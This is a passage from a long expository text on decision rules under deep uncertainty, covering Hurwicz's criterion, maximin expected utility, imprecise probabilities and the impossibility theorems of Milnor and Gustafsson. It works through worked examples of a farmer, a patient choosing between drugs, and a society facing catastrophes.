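The rule does balance the worst outcome against the best when the options' worst outcomes differ. In Sunstein's choice between an option with extremes of 10 and −5 and one with extremes of 15 and −6, it selects the second if λ is more than 1/6. It also deals well with the lost seed, which made the bare field the better choice under maximin and leximin. Melons that yield (−101, 90, 10) score 191λ − 101, and the bare field scores 100λ − 100, so the farmer plants melons if λ is more than 1/91, or about 0.011.

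### When the worst outcomes are equal

In the shared-catastrophe table, every act's worst outcome is −100. Every score therefore contains the term (1 − λ) × (−100), which cancels when the farmer compares scores. The comparison here includes lettuce, which yields (−100, −100, 100), as a fourth option.

| Act | Best | Worst | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (melons) | 90 | −100 | 190λ − 100 |
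| B (potatoes) | 50 | −100 | 150λ − 100 |
| C (bare field) | 0 | −100 | 100λ − 100 |
| F (lettuce) | 100 | −100 | 200λ − 100 |

All the acts tie if λ is 0, but for any positive λ, however small, the rule ranks them by their best outcomes alone, as maximax does. Without lettuce, the farmer plants melons, which seems sensible. When lettuce is available, even a farmer whose λ is 0.01, almost a complete pessimist, plants it. The farmer accepts ruin in a hot summer as well as in a flood because the best outcome from lettuce is 10 higher than the best from melons.

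If floods were impossible, melons would have a worst outcome of 10, and the rule would choose lettuce only if λ were more than 11/12. When a flood is possible, any λ above zero is enough, even though the farmer can't influence the flood. The same thing happens with Harsanyi's job-seeker. With the payoffs used earlier, the rule chooses Chicago only if λ is more than about 0.73 when a plane crash is the only danger. Once a fatal accident in New York is also possible, it chooses Chicago at every positive λ. The rule is a compromise only if the agent has some way to avoid the worst outcome, and the agent has none in the cases that paralyse maximin.

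The rule gives the patient no guidance, because the two drugs have the same best and worst outcomes and so tie at every weight. The payment to bereaved families raises E's worst outcome to −99, so the rule selects E at every weight below 1.

The society with 20 potential catastrophes does worse under Hurwicz's rule than under maximin. Every plan it can afford leaves some state in which it is destroyed, so the rule ranks the plans by their best outcomes alone. If exactly one catastrophe is coming, and surviving with money left over is slightly better than surviving without it, the rule selects the cheapest plan that leaves any chance of survival, which is to remove one catastrophe and keep the money that could have removed 14 more.

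### Outcomes between the extremes

Like Nehama's rule, Hurwicz's can rank a dominated act equal to the act that dominates it. Ordinary melons, (−100, 90, 10), dominate a variety that also ruins the farmer in a cool summer, (−100, 90, −100), but both score 190λ − 100. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), another of Pettigrew's posts, makes the general point that two acts with the same best and worst outcomes tie at every weight, however much their other outcomes differ.

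An agent could add a ban on dominated acts, as Savage did for minimax regret. But ignoring middle outcomes also leads to bad choices when neither act dominates. In an example adapted from Pettigrew's book, one act yields (1, 1.01, 1000.01) and another yields (0.99, 999.99, 1000). The first act's best and worst outcomes are each higher by 0.01, so Hurwicz's rule selects it at every weight, and the agent gives up almost 999 in the second state.

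The farmer's perfect forecast, which yields (−101, 89, 39), has the same structure. Its fee makes the best and worst outcomes each 1 lower than they would be if the farmer planted melons without the forecast, so the score also falls by 1, whatever the weight. The forecast adds 29 in a cool summer, but that changes neither extreme. A farmer who follows Hurwicz's rule therefore wouldn't pay a penny for it, just as the bettor in Radner and Marschak's game had no reason to watch more than one toss.

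This neglect does no harm in some choices. *Decision making under interval uncertainty* (Chinnakum, Berrout Ramos and colleagues, 2021) considers agents who know only a lower and an upper bound on what each act will gain. These agents have no information about middle outcomes for the rule to ignore, but the farmer does have such information, and the rule discards it.

### Why the rule looks only at extremes

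Hurwicz had an argument for discarding it. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains that his main interest was not the fixed weight but the whole class of rules that depend only on the best and worst outcomes. At the end of 1951 he proved that some plausible conditions force a rule into this class, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later helped him simplify the result. In Pettigrew's version there are four conditions:

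- The ranking of acts is transitive.
- An act that is at least as good as another in every state never ranks lower, and an act that is better in every state ranks higher (weak dominance).
- Relabelling the states makes no difference.
- Merging two states makes no difference to the ranking of two acts if each act has the same outcome in both states.

The last condition is invariance to state splitting, read in the other direction. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) wanted to describe an agent who has no information that singles out any state, and they did not assume a fixed list of states. They point out that someone who uses probabilities can express complete ignorance only by making all states equally likely. Those probabilities change whenever someone divides the states differently.

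Pettigrew proves the theorem for three states, and the farmer's numbers make the steps easy to follow.

1. Compare (90, −100, −100) with (−100, 90, 90). Each act has the same outcome in the second and third states, so the agent can merge those states, which leaves (90, −100) and (−100, 90). These differ only in the labels of the states, so they tie, and the original acts must tie as well.
2. Relabelling turns (−100, 90, 90) into (90, 90, −100). By transitivity, (90, −100, −100) ties with (90, 90, −100).
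3. Now take any act with a best outcome of 90 and a worst of −100, such as (90, 10, −100). It is at least as good in every state as (90, −100, −100), and (90, 90, −100) is at least as good as it. Weak dominance places it between two acts that tie, so it ties with both.

Melons therefore rank equal to both a crop that fails in two of the three states and a crop that fails in only one. The same steps work for any best and worst outcomes, so the middle outcome never affects the ranking. An act with a better best outcome and a better worst outcome than another must also rank higher, because replacing each act's middle outcome with its worst leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the first act better in every state.

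The theorem doesn't determine how to combine the two extremes. The weight could depend on how far apart they are, for example. To get a fixed weight, Pettigrew adds further conditions, including that two equally good options stay equally good when the agent multiplies all their payoffs by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each. Let λ be the sure payoff that is exactly as good as the act (1, 0, 0). If *v* is greater than *u*, multiplying the payoffs of both options by *v* − *u* and then adding *u* makes (*v*, *u*, *u*) exactly as good as a sure payoff of *u* + λ(*v* − *u*), which is the Hurwicz score.

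Hurwicz's rule also reduces to maximin if we require that averaging the payoffs of two tied acts, state by state, never produces a worse act. The acts (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both score λ, but their average, (0, ½, ½), scores only λ/2, so the requirement holds only if λ is 0.

A similar result holds for agents who can't list the states. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis 2010) describes each act only by its set of possible outcomes. Its main condition is that if every outcome of one act is at least as good as every outcome of another, adding the same new outcome to both must not make the first act rank below the second. For instance, a certain 50 is at least as good as "10 or 50", so adding −100 to both makes "−100 or 50" at least as good as "−100, 10 or 50". Likewise, "−100 or 10" is at least as good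 as a certain −100, and adding 50 to both gives the reverse comparison. The two acts therefore tie, and the possible 10 makes no difference. Nehama's rule, which compares worst outcomes and then best outcomes, also meets the conditions, so they don't require an agent to average the extremes.

### Giving weight to the middle

In the second step of Pettigrew's proof, an act ties with one that dominates it, so anyone who accepts the strong form of dominance must give up one of the other conditions. In *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, Jaffray and Cohen (1980) required choices to stay the same when the list of states changes, and found that ties could then not be transitive. Pettigrew instead keeps transitivity and gives up invariance to merging.

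His generalized rule sorts an act's outcomes from best to worst, *a*₁ ≥ *a*₂ ≥ … ≥ *a*ₙ, and gives each position its own weight:

λ₁*a*₁ + λ₂*a*₂ + … + λₙ*a*ₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. A cautious agent puts more weight on the later positions. Equal weights give Laplace's rule, and if every weight is positive, the rule respects the strong form of dominance. Suppose the farmer gives 0.2 to the best outcome, 0.3 to the middle one and 0.5 to the worst:

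| Act | Best | Middle | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, then the best crop | 89 | 39 | −101 | −21 |
| B (potatoes) | 50 | 40 | −100 | −28 |
| A (melons) | 90 | 10 | −100 | −29 |
| C (bare field) | 0 | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| F (lettuce) | 100 | −100 | −100 | −60 |

Under Hurwicz's rule, lettuce drops from first place to last, and the forecast, which covers only the three original acts, is worth buying. The ranking now also depends on how cautious the farmer is, since giving the best and worst outcomes equal weight would put melons ahead of potatoes. For the farmer, Hurwicz's rule is much better than maximin.

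It doesn't help the patient, because both drugs' outcomes still sort to (50, 50, −100). It also brings back leximin's problem that splitting a state can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with two states, X (−100, 50) beats Y (30, −100) if the best outcome has any weight. Splitting the first state gives (−100, −100, 50) and (30, 30, −100). With the farmer's weights, X then scores −70 and Y scores −35, so Y beats X.

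Pettigrew defends this sensitivity by arguing that an agent who cares about risk might reasonably treat an act with a best, a second-best and a worst case differently from an act with only a best and a worst. This is plausible when the extra case is a distinct possibility, but hard to believe when it comes only from dividing floods into weekday floods and weekend floods.

### Choosing the weight

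The definition of λ suggests measuring it by asking which sure payoff the agent considers as good as an act that yields 1 in one state and 0 in the others. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve did something similar with bets on drawing a red ball. They looked for the known chance of red that made people indifferent between betting at that chance and betting at an unknown one. If the unknown chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, and someone is indifferent between that bet and one with a known chance of 40%, that person's λ is 0.4. Such experiments don't show whether the weight a person uses is a good one.

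One argument for setting λ at one half is that ties should survive when gains are turned into losses. Someone who is indifferent between the act (1, 8) and a sure 2 has λ = 1/7. After the reversal, the act becomes (−1, −8), which scores −7, while the sure payoff becomes −2, so the tie is broken. Only λ = 1/2 preserves every such tie. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, also argues that any other weight would be irrational, though he applies the rule to upper and lower probabilities. Pettigrew rejects the requirement because a cautious person can reasonably care more about the possible loss of 8 than about the possible gain of 8. The dispute makes no difference to the farmer, because every positive λ leads to the same crop.

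An example from Schwarz shows why likelihood is hard to ignore. Someone walking in a park finds a discarded plastic bag, and a companion offers them a million pounds unless it contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case the walker must pay a penny. Maximin rejects the offer, and Hurwicz's rule accepts it unless the weight on the best outcome is almost zero. But if the stakes are £1,000 either way, Hurwicz's rule can't distinguish a bet against the tetrahedron from a bet on it. Almost anyone would take the first and refuse the second, yet both have the same best and worst outcomes, so the rule gives them the same score at every weight.

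A supporter could rightly reply that the walker isn't ignorant, since everyone knows roughly what discarded bags contain. But the rule can't use that knowledge, because it weights the best and worst outcomes, not the states. If the agent knows nothing about the states, no evidence can favor one weight over another.

Pettigrew doesn't think the weight needs evidence. He prefers to see it as an attitude to risk, on which rational people may differ, because calling it optimism makes it sound like a belief about the world. This is a reasonable defence of letting people choose their own weights. But the weight hardly works as an attitude to risk when all the acts share a catastrophe, since under Hurwicz's original rule a timid farmer and a reckless one both plant lettuce.

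Pettigrew himself uses the generalized weights to choose an agent's initial probabilities, which the agent then revises as evidence comes in. In *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020), he considers three states and scores each possible set of probabilities by how accurate it would be in each state. If the weights increase from the best case to the worst, as the farmer's do, the rule selects a probability of one third for every state. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rule selects those same numbers as the probabilities, in any order, so a bold patient could start out thinking either gene variant more common. Evidence about the variants could then lead her to correct her probabilities and choose drug D.

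## Bringing likelihoods back in

Maximin, leximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule all rank the patient's two drugs equally, even though D kills one person in a million and E kills one in two. They all fail because none of them lets the agent treat one state as more likely than another.

### Swapping the states

Swapping the labels of s1 and s2 gives each drug the other's row of payoffs. If a rule depends only on the rows and ranked D above E before the swap, it must rank E above D afterwards. But if the labels don't matter, the swap can't change the ranking, so the rule can't rank either drug above the other.

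In Gustafsson's statement of the underlying condition, two acts are equally good if they are the only ones available, they differ only in that the payoffs in two states are swapped, and the agent considers neither state more probable than the other. Maskin treats the irrelevance of labels as part of what ignorance means, unlike his more general conditions on reasonable choice. The condition therefore suits a patient who knows nothing about the variants, but not one who knows that the first is rare and the second common. Maximin and its relatives impose it on her anyway. Combining the payoffs in another way wouldn't help, because they don't contain the information she needs.

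### A probability for every state

The standard remedy is to give each state a probability and maximize expected utility. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the rare variant and *p*₂ the probability of the common one. Each drug yields 50 except in one state, where it yields 150 less, so the expected utilities are

D: 50 − 150*p*₁  and  E: 50 − 150*p*₂.

With the chances in the table, D scores almost exactly 50 and E scores −25. The patient doesn't need figures this precise, because D is better whenever *p*₁ is smaller than *p*₂. Small changes to the worst outcome also no longer decide the choice. The payment to bereaved families, which made maximin select E, raises E's score only to −24.5.

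Likelihoods help the farmer too. If hot and cool summers are equally likely, planting melons is better than leaving the field bare unless the chance of a flood is above about 98%, even if a flood also destroys the seed.

Someone who maximizes expected utility can still be cautious. With the earlier payoffs for Harsanyi's example, in which death is worth −100, the Chicago job is better if the chance of a crash is below about 27%. Someone who dreads death more might put it at −1,000,000 and would fly only if the chance were below about one in 25,000. In either case, a small enough risk leaves the choice unchanged, which satisfies Harsanyi's continuity requirement.

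Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be irrational, since the offer is free. If you choose the first bet, you are treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half, and if you choose the second, as at most one half. Likewise, he thought, people who follow maximin act as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so, and they are responsible for that estimate even if they never state it.

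The economist Daniel Ellsberg had already identified a gap in this kind of reasoning in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. He points out that someone who is indifferent between two bets may consider them equally likely to win, or may be following minimax and have noticed that the bets have the same worst outcome. A single choice can't distinguish these explanations. Harsanyi's description of maximin doesn't fit the drugs either, because the rule evaluates D as if s1 were certain and E as if s2 were certain, and no single assignment of probabilities can make both certain.

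A stronger argument relies on patterns of choice. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain postulates acts as if maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. One of these postulates, the sure-thing principle, holds that if two acts have the same payoff in some state, that payoff shouldn't affect which act the agent prefers. Maximin violates it in the farmer's case. If a flood yields −100 whatever the farmer does, melons and the bare field tie, but if it yielded 100 whatever the farmer did, maximin would rank melons higher because their worst payoff would be 10 rather than 0. Anyone who accepts the sure-thing principle therefore has to reject the tie.

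According to Harsanyi, maximin was the prevailing rule for decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, before expected utility displaced it. Sinn (1980) likewise described Savage's approach as the one most often accepted when probabilities are unknown.

An agent with no evidence can still use expected utility by adopting Laplace's rule of equal probabilities, as Harsanyi did for people choosing principles of justice. Rawls granted that equal probabilities were reasonable if one had to use probabilities for that choice, but he objected to using any without an empirical basis.

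For a patient who knows nothing about the gene variants, Laplace's rule gives both drugs a score of 0. This tie is harder to criticize than maximin's, because the rule no longer applies once she learns that one variant is rarer. The rule depends on how the agent divides up the states, but it is not the only rule with this problem. Sunstein objects more directly that someone who knows nothing about the states has no reason to think them equally likely, so assuming that they are is no better than assuming something very different.

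### Numbers without a basis

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line. He thought life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, but that nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Sunstein quotes, imagines asking a political scientist how likely Norway is to be a democracy in 3000. One could obtain a number, but Elster doubts anyone would consider acting on it. Sunstein likewise sees no basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance that artificial intelligence will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

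The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction because, he argued, we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein's remark about his Labradors applies to both this argument and Harsanyi's election bet. We may be able to infer probabilities from people's choices without gaining any reason to believe those probabilities.

Scepticism about probabilities can also go too far. The economist G. L. S. Shackle held that frequencies have no bearing on a single event. He imagined two cricket captains throwing a die, with Australia batting first on a one and England on any other number, and claimed that we could say only that we do not know who will bat first. Ellsberg answers that most of us would bet on England and offer good odds. Likewise, the patient will take a drug only once, but she has an obvious reason to prefer a risk of one in a million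 to a risk of one in two.

Ellsberg's own example is more difficult for Savage. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another holds 50 of each. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Most don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the second urn whether they are betting on red or on black. If they were using probabilities, preferring the second urn for red would mean that they gave red a chance below one half in the first urn, and preferring it for black would mean that they gave black a chance below one half there too. The two chances must add up to 1, so no probabilities fit these choices.

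Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, reports that people often remain attracted to the known urn after they notice the inconsistency, but this doesn't establish that they are right. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested that they might need more drill in following Savage's postulates. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with earlier critics that theories of aversion to unknown chances fail to show that these choices are rational. Peres notes, however, that Savage confined his theory almost entirely to "small worlds", where the agent can set out the problem completely.

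### Ranges instead of numbers

According to Sunstein, regulators rarely face complete ignorance, because they can often give a range of probabilities, such as a 1% to 5% chance of catastrophe. He calls this bounded uncertainty. It can be close to a known risk, as with a range of 1.99% to 2%, or close to complete ignorance, as with a range of 1% to 99%.

Officials can sometimes decide on a policy knowing only the range of its possible benefits. Breakeven analysis asks how large those benefits would have to be to justify the policy's cost. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should go ahead, even if they can't say which benefits in that range are more likely, because the lowest figure already exceeds the cost. The method gives no answer when the range extends to both sides of the breakeven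 point, as when a technology's benefits and harms could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion. Sunstein (2024) suggests that if an agency knows too little even for breakeven analysis, the best it can do may be to follow some version of maximin while it looks for the missing information.

Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) gives these difficult cases more weight. It calls unquantifiable probabilities a major blind spot of cost–benefit analysis, which has been central to American rulemaking since 1981, and considers the problem especially important for climate change, where tipping points could be disastrous. Both assessments may be correct, because unknown probabilities could be rare across regulation as a whole and still be common among potential catastrophes, the cases where people want to use maximin.

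### The lowest expected utility

Maximin expected utility turns such ranges into a general rule. The agent has a set *C* of probability distributions, calculates each act's expected utility under all of them, and scores the act by the lowest result:

*V*(*a*) = min over *p* in *C* of [ sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) ].

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the rule its best-known justification in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in final form in 1989.

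Suppose the patient's doctors can say only that the chance of the first variant is at most 1% and that the chance of the second is between 20% and 60%.

| Drug | Chance that it is fatal | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 to 0.01 | 48.5 | 50 |
| E | 0.2 to 0.6 | −40 | 20 |

The rule selects D by a wide margin. E scores lower under its most favourable distribution than D does under its least favourable one.

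The farmer also gets a usable ranking. If the chance of a flood is at most 10% and each kind of summer has a chance of at least 30%, the lowest expected utilities are 29 for potatoes, 23 for melons, −10 for the bare field and −40 for lettuce. Buying the perfect forecast and then planting the best of the original crops scores 40, so the farmer buys the forecast. Losing the seed in a flood lowers a crop's score by only 0.1.

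The society with 20 potential catastrophes can rank its plans too. If exactly one catastrophe is coming and each has a 2% to 10% chance of being the one, eliminating 15 of them leaves at most a 50% chance of destruction, while eliminating only one could leave a 98% chance.

If *C* contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every distribution, the rule is maximin, because for each act some distribution makes its worst state certain. Both drugs then score −100, so the rule again doesn't help the patient choose between them. The payment to bereaved families would also make the rule select E again.

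Gilboa and Schmeidler show which preferences lead to this rule. Under expected utility, an agent who prefers one act to another must also prefer a coin toss between the first act and any third act to a coin toss between the second and the third. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only when the third act yields the same result in every state.

Ellsberg's unknown urn illustrates the reason. Someone might prefer a known 40% chance of the prize to a bet on red from that urn. But a coin toss between betting on red and betting on black wins half the time, whatever the urn contains. A coin toss between the 40% chance and the bet on black might win only 20% of the time. The person can sensibly prefer the first coin toss, because the bet on black offsets the uncertainty in the bet on red, and the known gamble has no such uncertainty to offset.

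Gilboa and Schmeidler also assume uncertainty aversion, which means a coin toss between two equally good acts is never worse than either act. They prove that an agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy these two conditions, together with transitivity, completeness, continuity and a weak form of dominance.

This explains the choices people usually make with the urns. If the distributions in the set give red a chance of anywhere from 40% to 60% in the unknown urn, the rule treats a bet on either colour there as a 40% chance of winning, compared with 50% in the known urn. The rule also satisfies the strong form of dominance if the set is closed and every distribution in it gives every state a positive probability. This is why the bare field can't tie with potatoes in the farmer's example.

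### How wide should the set be?

The patient's choice depends on which distributions the set excludes, but the theorem doesn't specify which ones it should exclude. The theorem derives the set from an agent's preferences, whether or not the set fits the evidence. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) observe in *Attitude toward imprecise information* that Gilboa and Schmeidler's model doesn't include the agent's information.

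Evidence can't fix the width without a further standard. Suppose doctors test 100 randomly chosen people for D's fatal variant and find no carriers. A conventional 95% confidence limit puts the variant's frequency at no more than about 3%, which gives D a score of about 46. A stricter 99.9% limit allows almost 7%, which lowers the score to 40. The results logically rule out only a frequency of 100%, so a doctor who excluded nothing else would give D a score of about −100.

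This resembles the problem of choosing a threshold below which a danger doesn't count, but without the jump at the threshold. If the upper limit on D's risk rises from 1% to 1.1%, D's score falls by only 0.15.

The doctors may not need numerical limits. Suppose they know only that D's fatal variant is no more common than E's. Since the two chances can't add up to more than 1, the chance of D's variant is at most one half. D's lowest expected utility is then −25, while E's is still −100. Comparing the likelihoods is enough to end the paralysis, much as Anderson and Zachary's planners needed to say only that an extreme scenario was no more likely than a core one.

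However, ties can return well before the set includes every distribution, because the rule scores each act only by its least favourable distribution. If D's risk lies between 0 and 40% and E's lies between 20% and 40%, both drugs score −10. Raising D's upper limit to 41% makes the rule select E, although only D could turn out to be harmless.

Gajdos and colleagues offer a way to soften this. They start from the set *P* of distributions that the information allows, and under some further axioms they derive the score

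ε × (lowest expected utility over *P*) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre of *P*),

where ε, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's aversion to imprecise information. The centre is a kind of average of the set. When the upper limits are both 40%, it puts D's risk at 20% and E's at 30%, which gives D an expected utility of 20 and E one of 5. With ε at one half, D scores 5 and E scores −2.5, and D wins at every ε below 1.

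The formula amounts to shrinking the set towards its centre and then applying maximin expected utility. The width of the set an agent acts on therefore reflects both the information and the agent's attitude to it. Gajdos and colleagues prove that, given the same information, one agent is at least as averse to imprecision as another exactly when the first agent's set contains the second's. An observer who sees only one agent's choices can't tell whether a wide set comes from poor evidence or from aversion to imprecision. When doctors supply the set for a patient, or engineers supply an "uncertainty set" for a planning algorithm, it matters which of the two explains its width.

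Learning doesn't narrow the range of probabilities for an agent who begins with every distribution. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, an agent who learns something updates each distribution in the set separately and drops any that gave it zero probability. However reassuring a medical test result may be, it is a sure sign of the fatal variant on some of the agent's distributions and a sign of safety on others. After the update, the set still includes every probability for the variant. The agent has to exclude some distributions before looking at the evidence for the evidence to be of any use.

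### Allowing more than one answer

An agent with a set of distributions can use rules other than maximin expected utility, which judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare that rule with two others. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1974, permits any act that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality permits any act that no single alternative beats under every distribution. All three rules exclude an act if another beats it under every distribution, so with the doctors' original ranges they all select D.

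E-admissibility permits melons and potatoes, given the farmer's ranges and no forecast. Melons are best if a hot summer is likely enough, and potatoes if a cool one is. The bare field and lettuce aren't best under any of the distributions, so the rule excludes both.

If the set contains every distribution, E-admissibility permits both drugs, but it doesn't rank them equal as maximin does. When E's maker pays bereaved families, maximin selects E, but E-admissibility still permits D, which is best under any distribution that makes the common variant much more likely than the rare one. A careful supporter of maximin might have wanted a rule like this, which narrows the options and leaves the choice among the rest open. The patient avoids maximin's bad advice but still doesn't know which drug to take.

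The rules can also conflict. Suppose three acts yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the set contains every distribution over the two states. Maximin expected utility selects the third act, which guarantees 4. E-admissibility excludes it, because under every distribution one of the other acts has an expected utility of at least 5. Maximality permits it, since neither of the others beats it under every distribution.

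A defender of E-admissibility can ask why anyone would choose an act that isn't best on any view of the probabilities. An opponent can reply that the agent doesn't hold any one of those views and may reasonably want the guarantee. If the agent can toss a coin between the first two acts, the disagreement disappears, because the toss has an expected utility of 5 in both states, which beats the guaranteed 4.

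*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines both kinds of comparison in a single model. Choosing one act over another is objectively rational if the chosen act's expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high. With the doctors' original ranges, choosing D is rational in both senses. When both upper limits are 40%, neither drug is objectively better, and an agent who wants a complete ranking has to compare their lowest expected utilities.

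Someone who ranks options by their lowest scores can have reason to avoid information. Suppose a person has a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, and can exchange it for a certain 40. The bet's expected utility is 50, so the person keeps it. A friend who has seen the coin then offers to say either "heads if and only if a certain stranger's surname has an even number of letters" or "heads if and only if it has an odd number", whichever is true. The person knows nothing about the surname, and so allows an even number any probability from 0 to 1. After either report, heads could also have any probability. The bet's lowest expected utility falls to 0, so under maximin expected utility the person should take the 40.

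Someone who foresees this would pay up to 10 to avoid hearing the report, even though it is true and free. Under E-admissibility, the person may exchange the bet after hearing the report but may also keep it, because the bet is still best under some of the distributions.

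## What no rule without probabilities can satisfy

A set of probabilities helps an agent only if the agent can exclude some distributions. An agent who can't exclude any has to choose from the payoffs alone, using a rule such as maximin, leximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule or Laplace's rule. Each avoids a fault in one of the others but has a fault of its own. For example, leximin ranks the bare field last, but splitting a state can reverse its ranking. Several theorems show that no formula can avoid this kind of trade-off, so anyone choosing among the repairs has to decide which requirement to give up.

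### Milnor's comparison

The mathematician John Milnor compared the rules systematically in a 1951 memorandum, which he published in a book in 1954. He began with conditions that maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and Laplace's rule all meet. The agent has a complete and transitive ranking, the labels of acts and states make no difference, and an act that is better in every state ranks higher. He then found further conditions that single out each rule:

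- **Menu independence:** making another act available never changes the order of the existing acts. A limited version applies only if the new act wouldn't be the uniquely best one in any state.
- **Invariance:** splitting a state makes no difference.
- **Continuity:** small changes in payoffs never cause a jump in the ranking.
- **Scale:** multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every payoff, makes no difference.
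- **Bonus invariance:** adding the same amount to every act's payoff in a single state makes no difference.
- **Mixing:** averaging two tied acts, state by state, never produces a worse act.

| Rule | Further conditions that single it out |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | menu independence, bonus invariance |
| Maximin | menu independence, invariance, continuity, mixing |
| Hurwicz's rule | menu independence, invariance, continuity, scale |
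| Minimax regret | limited menu independence, invariance, continuity, mixing, bonus invariance |

Maximin broke Milnor's bonus invariance in Savage's guessing game, where an unavoidable tax made looking at a coin seem worthless. Hurwicz's rule breaks it too. The table implies that no rule meeting the shared conditions can combine menu independence, bonus invariance and invariance to splitting, because only Laplace's rule has the first two and it lacks the third. Arrow concluded that every rule proposed so far broke some reasonable axiom.

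The mixing condition reduced Hurwicz's weighted average to maximin, and together with continuity it does the same to every rule that depends only on the best and worst outcomes. By the theorem of Hurwicz and Arrow, melons tie with any act whose best outcome is 90 and whose worst is −100, including (−100, −100, 90) and (−100, 90, −100). By the mixing condition, the average of those two acts, (−100, −5, −5), is no worse than either. It can't be better than melons, because (−100, 90, 90) ties with melons and is at least as good as the average in every state. Melons, which can earn 90, are therefore only as good as a crop that earns at most −5. Repeating the argument lowers that crop's best outcome to −52.5, then to −76.25, approaching −100, so by continuity melons are only as good as certain ruin.

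This proof assumes that any payoff could occur in any state. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, question that assumption. A firm may earn less in a recession than in a boom, whatever it does in either. No crop earns 90 in a flood, so the farmer has no reason to consider an act that swaps the payoffs of a flood and a hot summer. Puppe and Schlag show that if every payoff in the bad states is below every payoff in the good ones, Milnor's axioms for maximin also allow a rule that ignores the bad states and applies maximin to the rest. If lettuce is not an option, this rule selects potatoes, which earn at least 40 in any summer. It would still select them if a flood also destroyed the seed.

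That would end the farmer's paralysis, but the axioms give no reason to ignore the flood. They are just as consistent with ordinary maximin, which in this case ignores the summers. A farmer who ignored floods would also see no difference between a crop that saves the house in a flood and one that doesn't. The argument doesn't apply to the patient, because either gene variant could bring death or recovery, depending on the drug. Puppe and Schlag prove that when payoffs overlap like this, Milnor's axioms, together with Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition about mixing acts with a sure result, again leave only maximin.

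### Five conditions that conflict

Milnor's shared conditions include only the weak form of dominance, which allows a tie between potatoes and a bare field. In 2022, Gustafsson proved that the strong form can't be combined with four other conditions that many people accept: transitivity, menu independence, invariance to splitting, and symmetry between states. Symmetry is the condition on swapped payoffs that makes the drugs tie for a patient who knows nothing about the variants.

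The proof needs three acts. Start with two states and two of the acts, *o*1 = (2, 1) and *o*2 = (1, 2). Then split the second state in two and add *o*3:

| Act | s1 | s2, first part | s2, second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *o*1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *o*2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *o*3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. Before the split, *o*1 and *o*2 differ only by a swap of the two states, so by symmetry they tie.
2. By invariance, they still tie after the split.
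3. By menu independence, they still tie when *o*3 becomes available.
4. If only *o*2 and *o*3 are available, they differ by a swap of the first and last columns, so by symmetry they tie.
5. By menu independence, *o*2 and *o*3 also tie when *o*1 is available.
6. By transitivity, *o*1 ties with *o*3.

But *o*3 is better than *o*1 in the middle column and equal to it in the others, so strong dominance requires the agent to prefer *o*3. The five conditions therefore contradict one another. A reader's comment on *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, where a similar contradiction appears, suggests that the conflict arises because someone who refuses to use probabilities has no principled way to weight the outcomes between the best and the worst.

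Every rule must break at least one of the conditions. The middle column below gives each rule's ranking of the three acts, and the last column lists all the conditions that Gustafsson says the rule breaks, in this example or in others.

| Rule | Ranking of the three acts | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | all tie | strong dominance |
| Leximin | *o*2 and *o*3 tie, *o*1 is last | invariance |
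| Protective criterion | *o*1 ties with *o*2, and *o*2 with *o*3, but *o*3 beats *o*1 | transitivity |
| Minimax regret | all tie | strong dominance, menu independence |
| Hurwicz's rule | all tie | strong dominance |
| Laplace's rule | *o*2 and *o*3 tie, *o*1 is last | invariance |

Patching a rule replaces one fault with another. Suppose an agent first discards any act that another available act dominates, and then applies maximin. If only *o*1 and *o*2 are available, the agent may take either. If *o*3, which dominates *o*1, is also available, the agent must discard *o*1 but may still take *o*2. The patched rule satisfies strong dominance but is menu-dependent.

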